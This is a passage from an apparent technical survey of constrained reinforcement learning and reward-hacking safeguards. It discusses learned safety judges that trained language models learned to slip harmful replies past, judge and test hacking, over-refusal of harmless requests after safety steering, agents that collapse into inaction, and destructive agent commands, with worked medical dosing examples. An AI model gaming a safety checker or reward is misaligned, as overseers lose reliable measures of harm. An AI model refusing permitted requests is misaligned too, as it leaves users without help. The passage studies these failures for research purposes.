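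The two WildGuard rows describe the same training run. Of 310 late responses that WildGuard passed with high confidence and gpt-oss-120b labeled harmful, Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 unsafe. The researchers would have seen no escape if they had used only Qwen3Guard. A second run showed a smaller rise that could have been chance, so the result is a warning sign rather than an established property of WildGuard.

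The reference judges are also learned models, and people often disagreed with them. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 late responses from two of the Jev probability runs. Of the 60 that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13 per cent had a final human label of harmful, so the reference judges' estimates of how much harm Jev passed were seven to nine times too high. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. The audit didn't cover early training, the rounded rewards or WildGuard, so people have not confirmed that harm grew in those runs.

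Sending more responses to another judge may not help much. Of the ten confidently passed responses whose final label was harmful, GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, which was the same response. Rao (2026) similarly found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that language model judges are mostly wrong on the same cases as Jev. Ten responses are too few to estimate how often a stronger judge would fail, but developers shouldn't assume that two judges make independent errors.

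### What separates sampling from training

Sampling returns only responses the model can already produce, and it does not change how often the model produces unsafe ones. Wachi and colleagues' theorems depend on this, because they assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Training can make an unsafe response rarer or more common, and the change affects later requests.

The two studies also used different rewards. Wachi and colleagues' reward model could score an unsafe response above a safe one. In Lee and colleagues' runs, the only reward on harmful requests came from judgements of harm, so an undetected harmful response could earn little or nothing more than a refusal. This may be why passed harm fell when Jev's probability was the reward. Some of their runs also rewarded helpfulness, but only on other requests. Rewarding it on harmful requests too, as *Safe RLHF* did, would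 bring back the competition between safe and unsafe responses, which these runs didn't test. Training with the Jev reward also increased over-refusal, with the Qwen models refusing 48 and 77 per cent of a set of borderline harmless requests, up from 18 per cent.

Evidence from outside safety shows that training against a fixed checker can work or fail. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths with another model's judgement as the reward. For one of them, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and from 16 to 47 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family. Accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. These results may have been so much worse than Jev's because a weak model can learn to refuse more easily than it can learn to solve maths problems.

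In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded those that passed a set of tests, which some wrong programs could also pass. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps of training. Untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

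### Agents that act over many steps

Lee and colleagues trained models to give single replies. Wachi and colleagues' theorems can apply to a long task if the system samples complete attempts independently and then picks one, but not if it chooses step by step or uses earlier scores to steer later attempts. Neither study shows whether an agent doing a long task would exploit a learned safety score more or less than a model giving single replies.

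Small errors could add up. If an agent makes 40 choices per attempt, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being an undetected unsafe action, about a third of its attempts will include at least one such action. Real choices are not independent, because each one changes the situation the agent faces next.

An agent that plans ahead must also predict future costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of constraint violations during training. An agent that looks for actions with low predicted cost tends to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. This can happen even when the safety metric itself is correct.

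Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, come closest to testing selection over many steps. A simulated robot generated up to 75 short sequences of actions, carried out five steps of the one that a checker scored highest, and then chose again, up to 40 times per task. The checker was a physics simulator with errors added. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 changed the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an error-free checker, the share fell to 4.5 per cent. The errors removed most of the safety benefit of selection, though on average selection was no worse than taking the first candidate.

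Khattar and colleagues also reapplied the filter-then-rank rule to saved decisions from runs with noisy position predictions. The number of decisions in which the rule picked an unsafe action that the checker had marked safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out of the five-candidate count because no candidate looked safe. Attempts with at least two such mistakes also became more common as the number of candidates grew. They chose the prediction errors themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a learned safety score would make such errors.

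## Adding further constraints and side-effect penalties

When a safety metric leaves out a harm, the obvious remedy is to add a constraint on that harm. If designers can't name the harm, they can penalise side effects in general, infer constraints from what experts do, or penalise individual steps that a program can recognise as wrong. Each approach has worked in some experiments and failed in others, and the failures often stem from something the designers had to know or assume beforehand.

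### Limiting the opposite harm

A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to a language model's internal activity as it runs to shift its behaviour without retraining. A vector that makes a model more willing to accept correction can also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) looked for a part of each vector they could remove to make the model refuse such requests again.

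Removing the wrong part could make the model refuse everything. The search therefore also limits how much of the vector's intended effect is lost and how much refusals of harmless requests increase. It uses the Lagrangian method, with a separate adjustable weight for each limit, although it isn't reinforcement learning.

In training runs on Qwen2.5-14B, the model initially refused more harmless requests than the limit allowed, because it refuses harmful and harmless requests through partly shared internal features. The weight on that limit rose over the first 150 steps, which reduced those refusals.

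The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when Li and Kasneci left limits out. The figures are changes from the same model without steering, in percentage points except for the intended effect, which a language model scored from 0 to 10.

| | Successful attacks | Intended effect | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
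| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Dropping the limit on false refusals reduced successful attacks by only another 1.4 points but raised false refusals by 15 points. Someone who looked only at successful attacks would choose the last row, where the model refuses about half of the harmless requests.

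A paired limit can fail, as in the fourth row, where false refusals rose by 9.8 points even though the limit on them was still in force. During training, the limit applied to the probability of words such as "cannot" among the first four tokens of a reply, as a stand-in for false refusals. Li and Kasneci also trained with the vector at half the strength used in the test, and on different requests. Any of these differences could explain the rise. Li and Kasneci say their method doesn't guarantee that the limits hold exactly. Baldisseri and colleagues' insulin agent also exceeded its limit on high blood sugar.

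### When the limits leave no policy

Every added limit rules out some policies. In the vasopressor example with doses from 0 to 4, suppose the designers learn to measure the harm the drug does and limit that too.

| Limit on low pressure | Limit on drug harm | Doses that meet both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | None |

Randomising between doses can't satisfy the limits in the last row, because any mixture that keeps low pressure at 0.05 causes at least 0.14 of drug harm. The third row is already borderline, because dose 2 only just meets both limits, and Paternain and colleagues' proof that a weight can reproduce a limit requires a policy strictly below every limit.

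Lagrangian training has no built-in check for conflicting limits. In the last row, both weights keep rising, staff effort counts for less and less, and the agent keeps switching between doses 2 and 3. A cap on the weights, like the one in *GPAgentBench-2K*, stops the growth but leaves the limits unmet.

Two incompatible limits are still easier to notice than the problem they replace, a single limit that is too strict. The records look good under a single strict limit, like the earlier one of 0.025 on low pressure, but incompatible limits keep at least one recorded cost too high, and someone has to decide which limit to relax.

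### Relative reachability

Pairing only works for harms that designers have thought of. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, sought a penalty for harms that nobody had listed. They subtract it from the reward at each step, so that the agent maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *s′* is the baseline state used for comparison, *d* measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β is the penalty weight. The weight matters because some lasting changes are part of the task, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, while others are avoidable, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

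Their measure of departure counts the options that the agent has lost. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it surely can. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the set 𝒮:

$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose a robot can stand in three places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 12 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only 6, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 3, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot could restore the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so breaking the second vase would add nothing to it.

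Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that the agent didn't cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing good work after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Causing harm that inaction would also have caused |

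They tested the first problem in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalised using relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0, because it took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

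In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so several versions of the penalty led the agent to save it, collect the reward and put it back on the belt. In medicine, a penalty on every departure from inaction would count a patient's survival as a side effect if the patient would have died without treatment.

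Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided these problems, but designers may find this result hard to reproduce. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best true performance score, which was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score for a real task would have little need for a general penalty.

They also note that the exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, and that the baseline needs a simulator. The stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it receives no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because the spill is compared with the crash.

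For the hypotension agent, it's unclear whether doing nothing means stopping the vasopressor or leaving the dose unchanged. If it means stopping the vasopressor, almost any dose looks harmless compared with the result, since the patient's blood pressure may collapse without the drug. If it means leaving the dose unchanged, the agent isn't penalized for letting an excessive dose continue.

### What SafeLife found

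*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a goal square and 1 point for each unwanted cell it removes. To test whether the agent avoids side effects, the levels also contain green patterns that are easy to destroy but don't affect the reward.

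Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty with a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ points for each cell that differed from its starting value and got them back if the cell returned to that value. In levels where nothing moved by itself, λ = 1 gave a reasonable compromise, although safety remained poor. With larger values of λ, agents tended to do nothing and never finished.

Other levels contained spawners, which create living cells at random, so the penalty grew soon after the start whatever the agent did. If a spawner fills 20 empty cells, an agent with a penalty weight of 1 loses 20 points, more than the 18 it earns for filling six goal squares. Training ran straight from one level into the next, so an agent that finished a level immediately faced the early losses of another. Wainwright and Eckersley report that this discouraged agents from starting new episodes.

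The penalty also rewarded agents for undoing natural change. In an otherwise empty area, an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns. Agents trained with the penalty were therefore less safe towards those patterns than agents trained without it. On a task that only required walking to an exit, even mild penalties almost stopped agents from finding it, without making them safer. A dosing agent with a starting-state baseline would have a similar incentive to undo natural change, because a patient who recovers no longer matches the state in which they arrived.

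Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a second agent solely to avoid side effects in SafeLife and penalised the main agent for choosing differently from it. The second agent remained useful on tasks it hadn't trained on. But depending on the penalty's weight, policies with few side effects often completed little of their task.

### A general penalty is still one number

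A general penalty can miss harms, just as a specific one can. Relative reachability gives every state the same importance, so losing access to a thousand trivial states is penalized more than losing access to one very important state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people how much weight to give each state, which would require those people to judge what matters.

The penalty also depends only on what the state records. If the state includes blood pressure but nothing about the gut, two patients who differ only in whether the gut is damaged are in the same state. Harm that leaves no lasting effect, such as an hour of pain, removes no options and may add nothing to the penalty.

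*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also argues that penalties of this kind protect the agent's own options and not those of the people it affects. For example, a care robot that locked a patient's door and kept the key would take away many of the patient's options without losing any of its own.

Research since 2025 has revised parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline because it penalises the agent only once for each action and does not penalise inaction. Li and colleagues measure their harm rate against a reference treatment, which suits medicine better than an inaction baseline but requires someone to choose the treatment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which is related to relative reachability and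 penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. It addresses the problem of choosing β by adjusting the penalty weight during use, with guarantees on how often violations occur, but these guarantees cover only violations that the method can score.

For language models that use software tools, some researchers instead list the changes each task allows and count any others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, where a check of the goal alone would have missed them. Counting changes can still miss harm caused by reading. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that recent tests of this kind focus on actions that change something and treat reading as wasted effort at worst. It studies cases where reading an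 item prevents the agent from making a change it needs later.

### Inferring constraints from doctors

Doctors avoid many harms that no designer has written down. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tried to recover those constraints from hospital records, including those of 14,313 patients with sepsis. Their method has four steps:

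1. Train a model to imitate the doctors and to predict how patients respond.
2. Ask this model for treatment that earns an unusually high reward, and treat its output as examples of broken constraints.
3. Train a cost function that is low for the doctors' treatment and high for the generated treatment.
4. Train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping this learned cost under a limit.

The cost function takes the patient's whole history as input, because doctors give different doses to patients who look identical at one moment. It also weights each time step by importance. The learned cost rose with organ failure and lactate, and it rose when blood pressure or heart rate left the normal range, although nobody had specified these links.

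Fang and colleagues also found that patients with higher costs died more often, and took this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But sicker patients die more often even with good treatment, so a cost that rises with organ failure would show the same pattern.

The table compares vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The unconstrained agent is an earlier sepsis agent, and the researchers devised the written cost themselves.

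| | Doctors | Unconstrained agent | Written cost | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The hand-written cost function gave a penalty of 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1 and another penalty of 1 for more than two litres of fluid in four hours. The resulting policy almost stopped giving vasopressors, with a highest dose of 0.0011. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the cost function treating all patients alike and ignoring how far a limit was exceeded. That can't be the whole explanation, because a dose of 0.2 or 0.5 carries no penalty. The training method may have led the policy to imitate the treatment of patients who had no violations, many of whom needed no vasopressors.

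The paper describes the policy with the inferred cost as not overly conservative. Yet the policy's highest dose is 0.11, near the bottom of the range the paper calls typical (0.1 to 0.2). Doctors gave some patients at least seven times as much. If even a few of those patients needed the higher dose, the policy would undertreat them, and neither measure in the table would show it.

This conflicts with their report that the policy's vasopressor doses differed from the doctors' by 1.13 on average, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. A policy whose doses never exceed 0.11 couldn't differ by more than 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11), so the two results must come from different scales or different versions of the policy.

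### How much the inferred cost helped

To estimate the effect on survival, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, selected the half whose doctors' doses were closest to the policy's, and counted the survivors. An uninformative policy would score 50 per cent. Their policy scored 60.0, compared with 51.2 for the unconstrained agent. But the same learning method with no cost function scored 58.9, so most of the improvement came from the method rather than the inferred constraint.

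This measure also favours low doses. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, so a policy that gives hardly any matches their doses mainly for patients who were likely to survive anyway. The policy with the written cost, which gave almost no vasopressor, still scored 59.9 when Fang and colleagues compared vasopressor doses alone.

They also applied the method to mechanical ventilation, where the agent sets air pressure and oxygen. Its pressure settings were closer to the doctors' than those of the other policies tested. Its outcomes, estimated from old records, scored 0.86, slightly above the best competing agent's 0.84, but always choosing the highest settings scored 1.01. That score reflects the weakness of the estimate more than any merit in the highest settings, so the learned policy's small lead deserves caution too.

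### If the experts overtreat

The method cannot recognise a harm that doctors routinely cause. Suppose doctors often give too much of a drug, and a few correctly give less. An invented set of 1,000 decisions by doctors and 1,000 generated ones shows what a simple classifier would learn if trained to tell them apart.

| Dose | Doctors' decisions | Generated decisions | Chance that a decision is generated |
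|---|---|---|---|
| Customary excess | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Correct lower dose | 10 | 90 | 90% |

If the classifier's output serves as the cost, the better treatment gets a higher cost than the excess. Step 2 of the method makes this more likely because it treats an unusually high reward as a sign that the agent broke a rule. Some treatments earn a high reward because they exploit the reward function, but others may be better than what the doctors did.

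Fang and colleagues assume that the experts are optimal and acknowledge that this may not hold. Evidence from sepsis treatment suggests it doesn't, because doctors often gave the maximum fluid dose to patients who already had too much fluid, which is one of Festor and colleagues' four hazards. A constraint inferred from their decisions would probably permit this.

### Penalising steps that a program can check

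*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that act for people, for instance by telephoning a bank. Such an agent can succeed while breaking rules that don't affect the result, such as a ban on calling outside business hours. It can't learn those rules from a reward for success, but a program can easily check whether it follows them.

The program compares every action with a fixed set of rules. It penalizes the specific action that breaks a rule and credits an action that fulfils one, such as making a required check. The agent still earns a reward for completing the task.

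The rules can also help an agent learn from failed attempts. Developers often train language-model agents by sampling several attempts at one task and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing from them. Scoring the attempts against the rules as well can still rank a careful failure above a destructive one.

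Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. Destructive commands, such as deleting a database, counted as violations. The figures are averages over five runs.

| | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

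Violations fell almost sixfold, and the agent didn't achieve this by becoming passive. The difference in tasks completed is well within the variation between runs. But both completion rates are close to zero because so small a model can rarely solve these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties would make a more capable agent less successful. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in more capable agents and name this as the next thing to test. On simpler artificial tasks that their agents could solve, almost every episode became free of violations while success stayed high.

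The extra activity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it didn't lead to more completed tasks. In a separate experiment on fixing software bugs, training raised productive actions from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi point out that part of this rise came directly from the reward, since the agent was rewarded for running tests and making edits.

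### The inaction trap and the limits of rules

A penalty without a reward for success can teach an agent to do nothing. Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems with only a penalty for failed steps, and in all three runs it stopped making real attempts. When they added a credit for progress, one run recovered fully and the other two still collapsed. They advise designers to penalise only specific actions, never a lack of progress, and to keep the outcome reward as the main incentive. They also advise showing the agent a few examples of compliance and giving credit for it, because an agent can't earn credit for something it never tries.

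Even with an outcome reward, badly chosen rules can cause the same collapse. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent to avoid risky changes altogether. Rules drawn from the airline's policy prevented this, but the training reward rose only to 0.35, compared with 0.50 for the outcome reward alone. Rules can specify which changes to a booking are allowed, but not which of those changes a particular customer wants.

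Replacing the program with a learned judge didn't solve the problem. In one test, the judge was a copy of the agent's own model. It caught every violation, but about 6 per cent of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on its judgements committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, while agents trained on the exact rules committed 0.38 and completed 33 per cent of tasks. The spread suggests that the 33 per cent came entirely from one run of three, which completed every task.

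The rules came from people who knew the domain, and Li and Shi leave discovering them automatically as an open problem. They made some progress where every tool was labeled by whether it reads, changes, checks or submits something. Three general rules based on those labels worked almost as well as handwritten ones. Even a precise rule can leave a specific gap, as Jia and colleagues' penalty on jumps in vasopressor dose did.

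### What designers need to know beforehand

| Method | What designers must know | Harm it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired limit | The opposite harm, a way to measure it, and levels that some policy can meet | Any third harm |
| General side-effect penalty | A sensible baseline, a penalty weight, and which facts the state must record | Harm that is temporary, unrecorded, or suffered only by other people |
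| Inferred constraint | Whose behaviour to trust | Harm that the experts themselves often cause |
| Checkable penalty | Which actions are wrong, precisely enough for a program to detect them | Harm from actions that the rules permit |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unmentioned attributes still applies to whatever is in the last column. The methods differ in what they require when designers have never thought of gut damage. A paired limit on lactate would help only if the designers already suspected that the drug could do such harm. They could ban the maximum dose without knowing why it is dangerous, but the agent could then give the next highest. A side-effect penalty could discourage the damage without anyone naming it, if the state recorded the gut's condition. An inferred constraint could keep doses down if doctors had in fact held back, even if no record explained why.

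## Keeping the policy near a trusted one and blocking actions

Designers can limit a harm that the safety metric omits, even without knowing what it is, by keeping the agent close to a reference policy whose results they trust. If doctors rarely damage patients' guts, an agent that treats patients almost as the doctors do will rarely do so either. Designers can also add a shield, which checks actions at run time and blocks those it predicts will cause harm. A shield can correct a policy after training, but it protects only against harms that someone has chosen to predict.

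### Why closeness limits unnamed harms

One measure of closeness is the chi-squared divergence. Let *μ*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps discounted. The divergence from the reference policy is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and infinite if the agent does something the reference policy never does. For any harm *h*, a standard inequality gives

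$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h]\big| \le \sigma_{\text{ref}}(h)\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where σ<sub>ref</sub>(*h*) is the standard deviation of the harm under the reference policy. The guarantee for constrained pessimistic sampling is a special case. Nobody has to measure *h* to keep the divergence small, so the inequality covers gut damage even if the designers have never thought of it.

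In the vasopressor example with doses from 0 to 4, suppose doctors give dose 2 to 80 per cent of patients and doses 1 and 3 to 10 per cent each. The omitted drug harm then averages 0.064, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The table lists policies from worst to best designer's score.

| Policy | Divergence | Highest possible drug harm | Actual drug harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 | −0.209 |
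| Dose 2 for 61%, dose 3 for 39% | 1 | 0.092 | 0.091 | −0.220 |
| Dose 3 for everyone | 9 | 0.148 | 0.140 | −0.250 |
| Dose 4 for everyone | Infinite | No bound | 0.300 | −0.405 |

The second row shows the best score an agent can get with a divergence of at most 1. This agent does slightly worse than the doctors because its score still omits the drug harm, but it avoids most of the loss.

Many methods instead compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state, which is easier to calculate, but small differences can add up over time. Suppose doctors have a 1 per cent chance of raising a stable patient's dose in any hour, and an agent has a 5 per cent chance. Over 48 hours, the chance of at least one increase is 38 per cent with the doctors and 91 per cent with the agent. The agent's patients end up in states that the doctors' patients seldom reach, and a measure based on *μ* includes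 that difference. For a language model that gives single replies, the requests don't depend on what the model does, so comparing the probabilities of whole responses is enough.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a proxy reward and an assumed correlation, *r*, between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. An earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues maximises the proxy minus a penalty for divergence from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, and maximise the return under the worst of them.

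Scale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let *p* be the new policy's average proxy reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward changes by at least

$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

The first term is the gain in the proxy, reduced because the correlation is imperfect. The second is the largest possible loss elsewhere. Raising the proxy accounts for *p*² of the total divergence χ². The rest is change that doesn't affect the proxy, and in the worst case all of it is harmful. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the guarantee is as follows.

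| Correlation *r* | Divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | At least +0.59 |
| 0.9 | 5 | At least +0.03 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | At least −0.25 |

The guarantee requires the agent to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits, because the true reward could be anything elsewhere. It also requires the right value of *r*, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in a traffic task to 0.9 in a blood sugar task. They acknowledge that this method leaves it unclear which worst case is meaningful.

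Across five tasks, the new method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. One of the tasks, a pandemic simulation, directly tests an omitted harm because its proxy leaves out political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections.

The agents trained for the worst case, so their better worst-case results are partly expected. In a broader check on the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. Their agents had higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations. The reference policy did worst throughout, so staying near it left room for improvement.

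Measuring the divergence also introduces error. The researchers train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate how much more often each behaviour occurs under the agent than under the reference policy. In the original code for the earlier method, the classifier was trained too little, and agents still visited situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits and improved the earlier method's worst-case returns. In the pandemic and blood sugar tasks, the classifier detected no such visits under any method, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

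### Keeping a sepsis agent within recorded practice

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, used records of 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis. Their agent chooses a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose every four hours, and its reward rises as organ failure improves. It has limits on low oxygen saturation and low urine output. The method adds a further limit in three steps:

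1. Train a classifier, called the guardian, to recognise combinations of patient condition and treatment that are common in the records.
2. Build a simulator that predicts a patient's next condition from similar recorded patients.
3. Train the policy in the simulator with constrained policy optimization, adding a cost of 1 for each step outside the familiar region and limiting the total.

Here, keeping a policy close means keeping it inside a familiar region, rather than making it match how often doctors give each treatment. Yan and colleagues object to methods that restrict only actions, because a series of familiar actions can still lead a patient into an unfamiliar condition. They prove that, with enough data, a policy that meets the limit stays in the familiar region for a set number of steps with high probability.

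| | Doctors | Vital-sign limits only | Guardian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 4.34 | 50.5 | 1.24 | 4.34 |
| Decisions close to the doctors' | – | Almost none | 57% | 55% |
| Estimated mortality | 6.3% | Not available | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Average total reward | 73.5 | 7.7 | 112.3 | 111.0 |

With only the vital-sign limits, the agent changed the vasopressor dose almost 12 times as much as doctors did. Yan and colleagues report that it still reduced the number of unsafe vital-sign readings, so someone who checked only those readings could have thought the agent was an improvement. But its reward also collapsed, so it was not gaming its objective.

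The combined method's estimated mortality is 78 per cent lower than the doctors', but this figure comes from simulated patients. The test simulator is the same kind of nearest-neighbour model as the training simulator, so a policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors could also score well in the test.

The guardian also can assess familiarity only from the features in the patient's state, and the 13 used in this study include neither blood pressure nor lactate. A high vasopressor dose may be common for patients whose blood pressure has collapsed, and the guardian would accept the same dose for a patient with normal blood pressure if the 13 features matched.

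### If the reference policy overtreats

An agent kept close to doctors' practice may also keep their mistakes. Suppose the doctors in the dosing example usually give too much, with dose 3 for 80 per cent of patients and doses 2 and 4 for 10 per cent each. Even an agent trained on the true value would give dose 3 to 61 per cent of patients if its divergence could not exceed 1, because the limit applies equally to helpful and harmful changes.

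Yan and colleagues reply that doctors' individual decisions are often safe but may not produce the best long-term treatment when combined. An agent can choose among the decisions doctors already make while considering the patient's whole stay. They add that explicit safety costs can rule out dangerous treatments that appear in the records.

The guardian leaves more room for improvement than a limit on divergence. If one patient in ten already receives dose 2, that dose is familiar, and the agent can give it to everyone, even though the divergence would be 9. The extra room helps only if some doctors already treat patients better and the reward or a limit favours what they do. If the reward doesn't include drug harm, the agent may choose the highest familiar dose instead.

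The reply also works only if someone has thought of the right safety cost. A guardian trained on the AI Clinician's records would probably allow the maximum fluid doses, because doctors often gave them to patients who already had too much fluid. Limits on low oxygen and low urine output don't directly penalise excess fluid either.

### Holding each score where it still tracks quality

Developers can also restrict optimisation by deciding in advance how high each score should go. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the reply matched the words of a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures in place of human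 judgements of quality.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two peaks found separately. They located the best pair by fitting a surface to quality measurements from several runs.

Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while holding each score at its proxy point. If a score overshoots, its Lagrangian weight can become negative and push it back down. For a learned safety score, this could remove the incentive to refuse ever more requests, though they didn't test that.

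The constrained method produced better replies than a fixed weighting of the scores, and their quality stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. The targets had to be fairly precise, because quality levelled off early when they were 10 per cent too low and over-optimisation returned when they were 10 per cent too high. Finding the targets also requires at least occasional measurements of true quality.

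Later methods try to do without such measurements. Liu and colleagues replace them with an assumed correlation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever value estimates disagree or simulated human raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in Singha's tests. The method assumes that disagreement is greater where the reward is more wrong. If every rater overlooks gut damage, they may all agree, and the reward for causing it is then barely reduced.

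### The gap between training patients and new ones

Staying near familiar doses doesn't help if a new patient responds to them differently. Kwon and colleagues built a diabetes simulator to test this. Its virtual patients are children, adolescents and adults in three treatment groups: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each combination of age and treatment group, they trained eight constrained algorithms on one patient, then tested them on nine others over seven simulated days.

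Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89 per cent of the time. For new patients, this fell to between 74 and 78 per cent. The eighth algorithm reached only 37 per cent even on its training patients, so poor generalisation doesn't explain its failure.

To close the gap, Kwon and colleagues added a shield that forecasts each patient's blood sugar from that patient's recent history. At each decision, it follows these rules:

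1. Below 60 mg/dL, favour 15 grams of rescue carbohydrate and discourage any insulin.
2. At 80 mg/dL or above, pair the policy's most likely insulin doses with every available meal size, and forecast the result of each pair.
3. Penalise any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set below 180.
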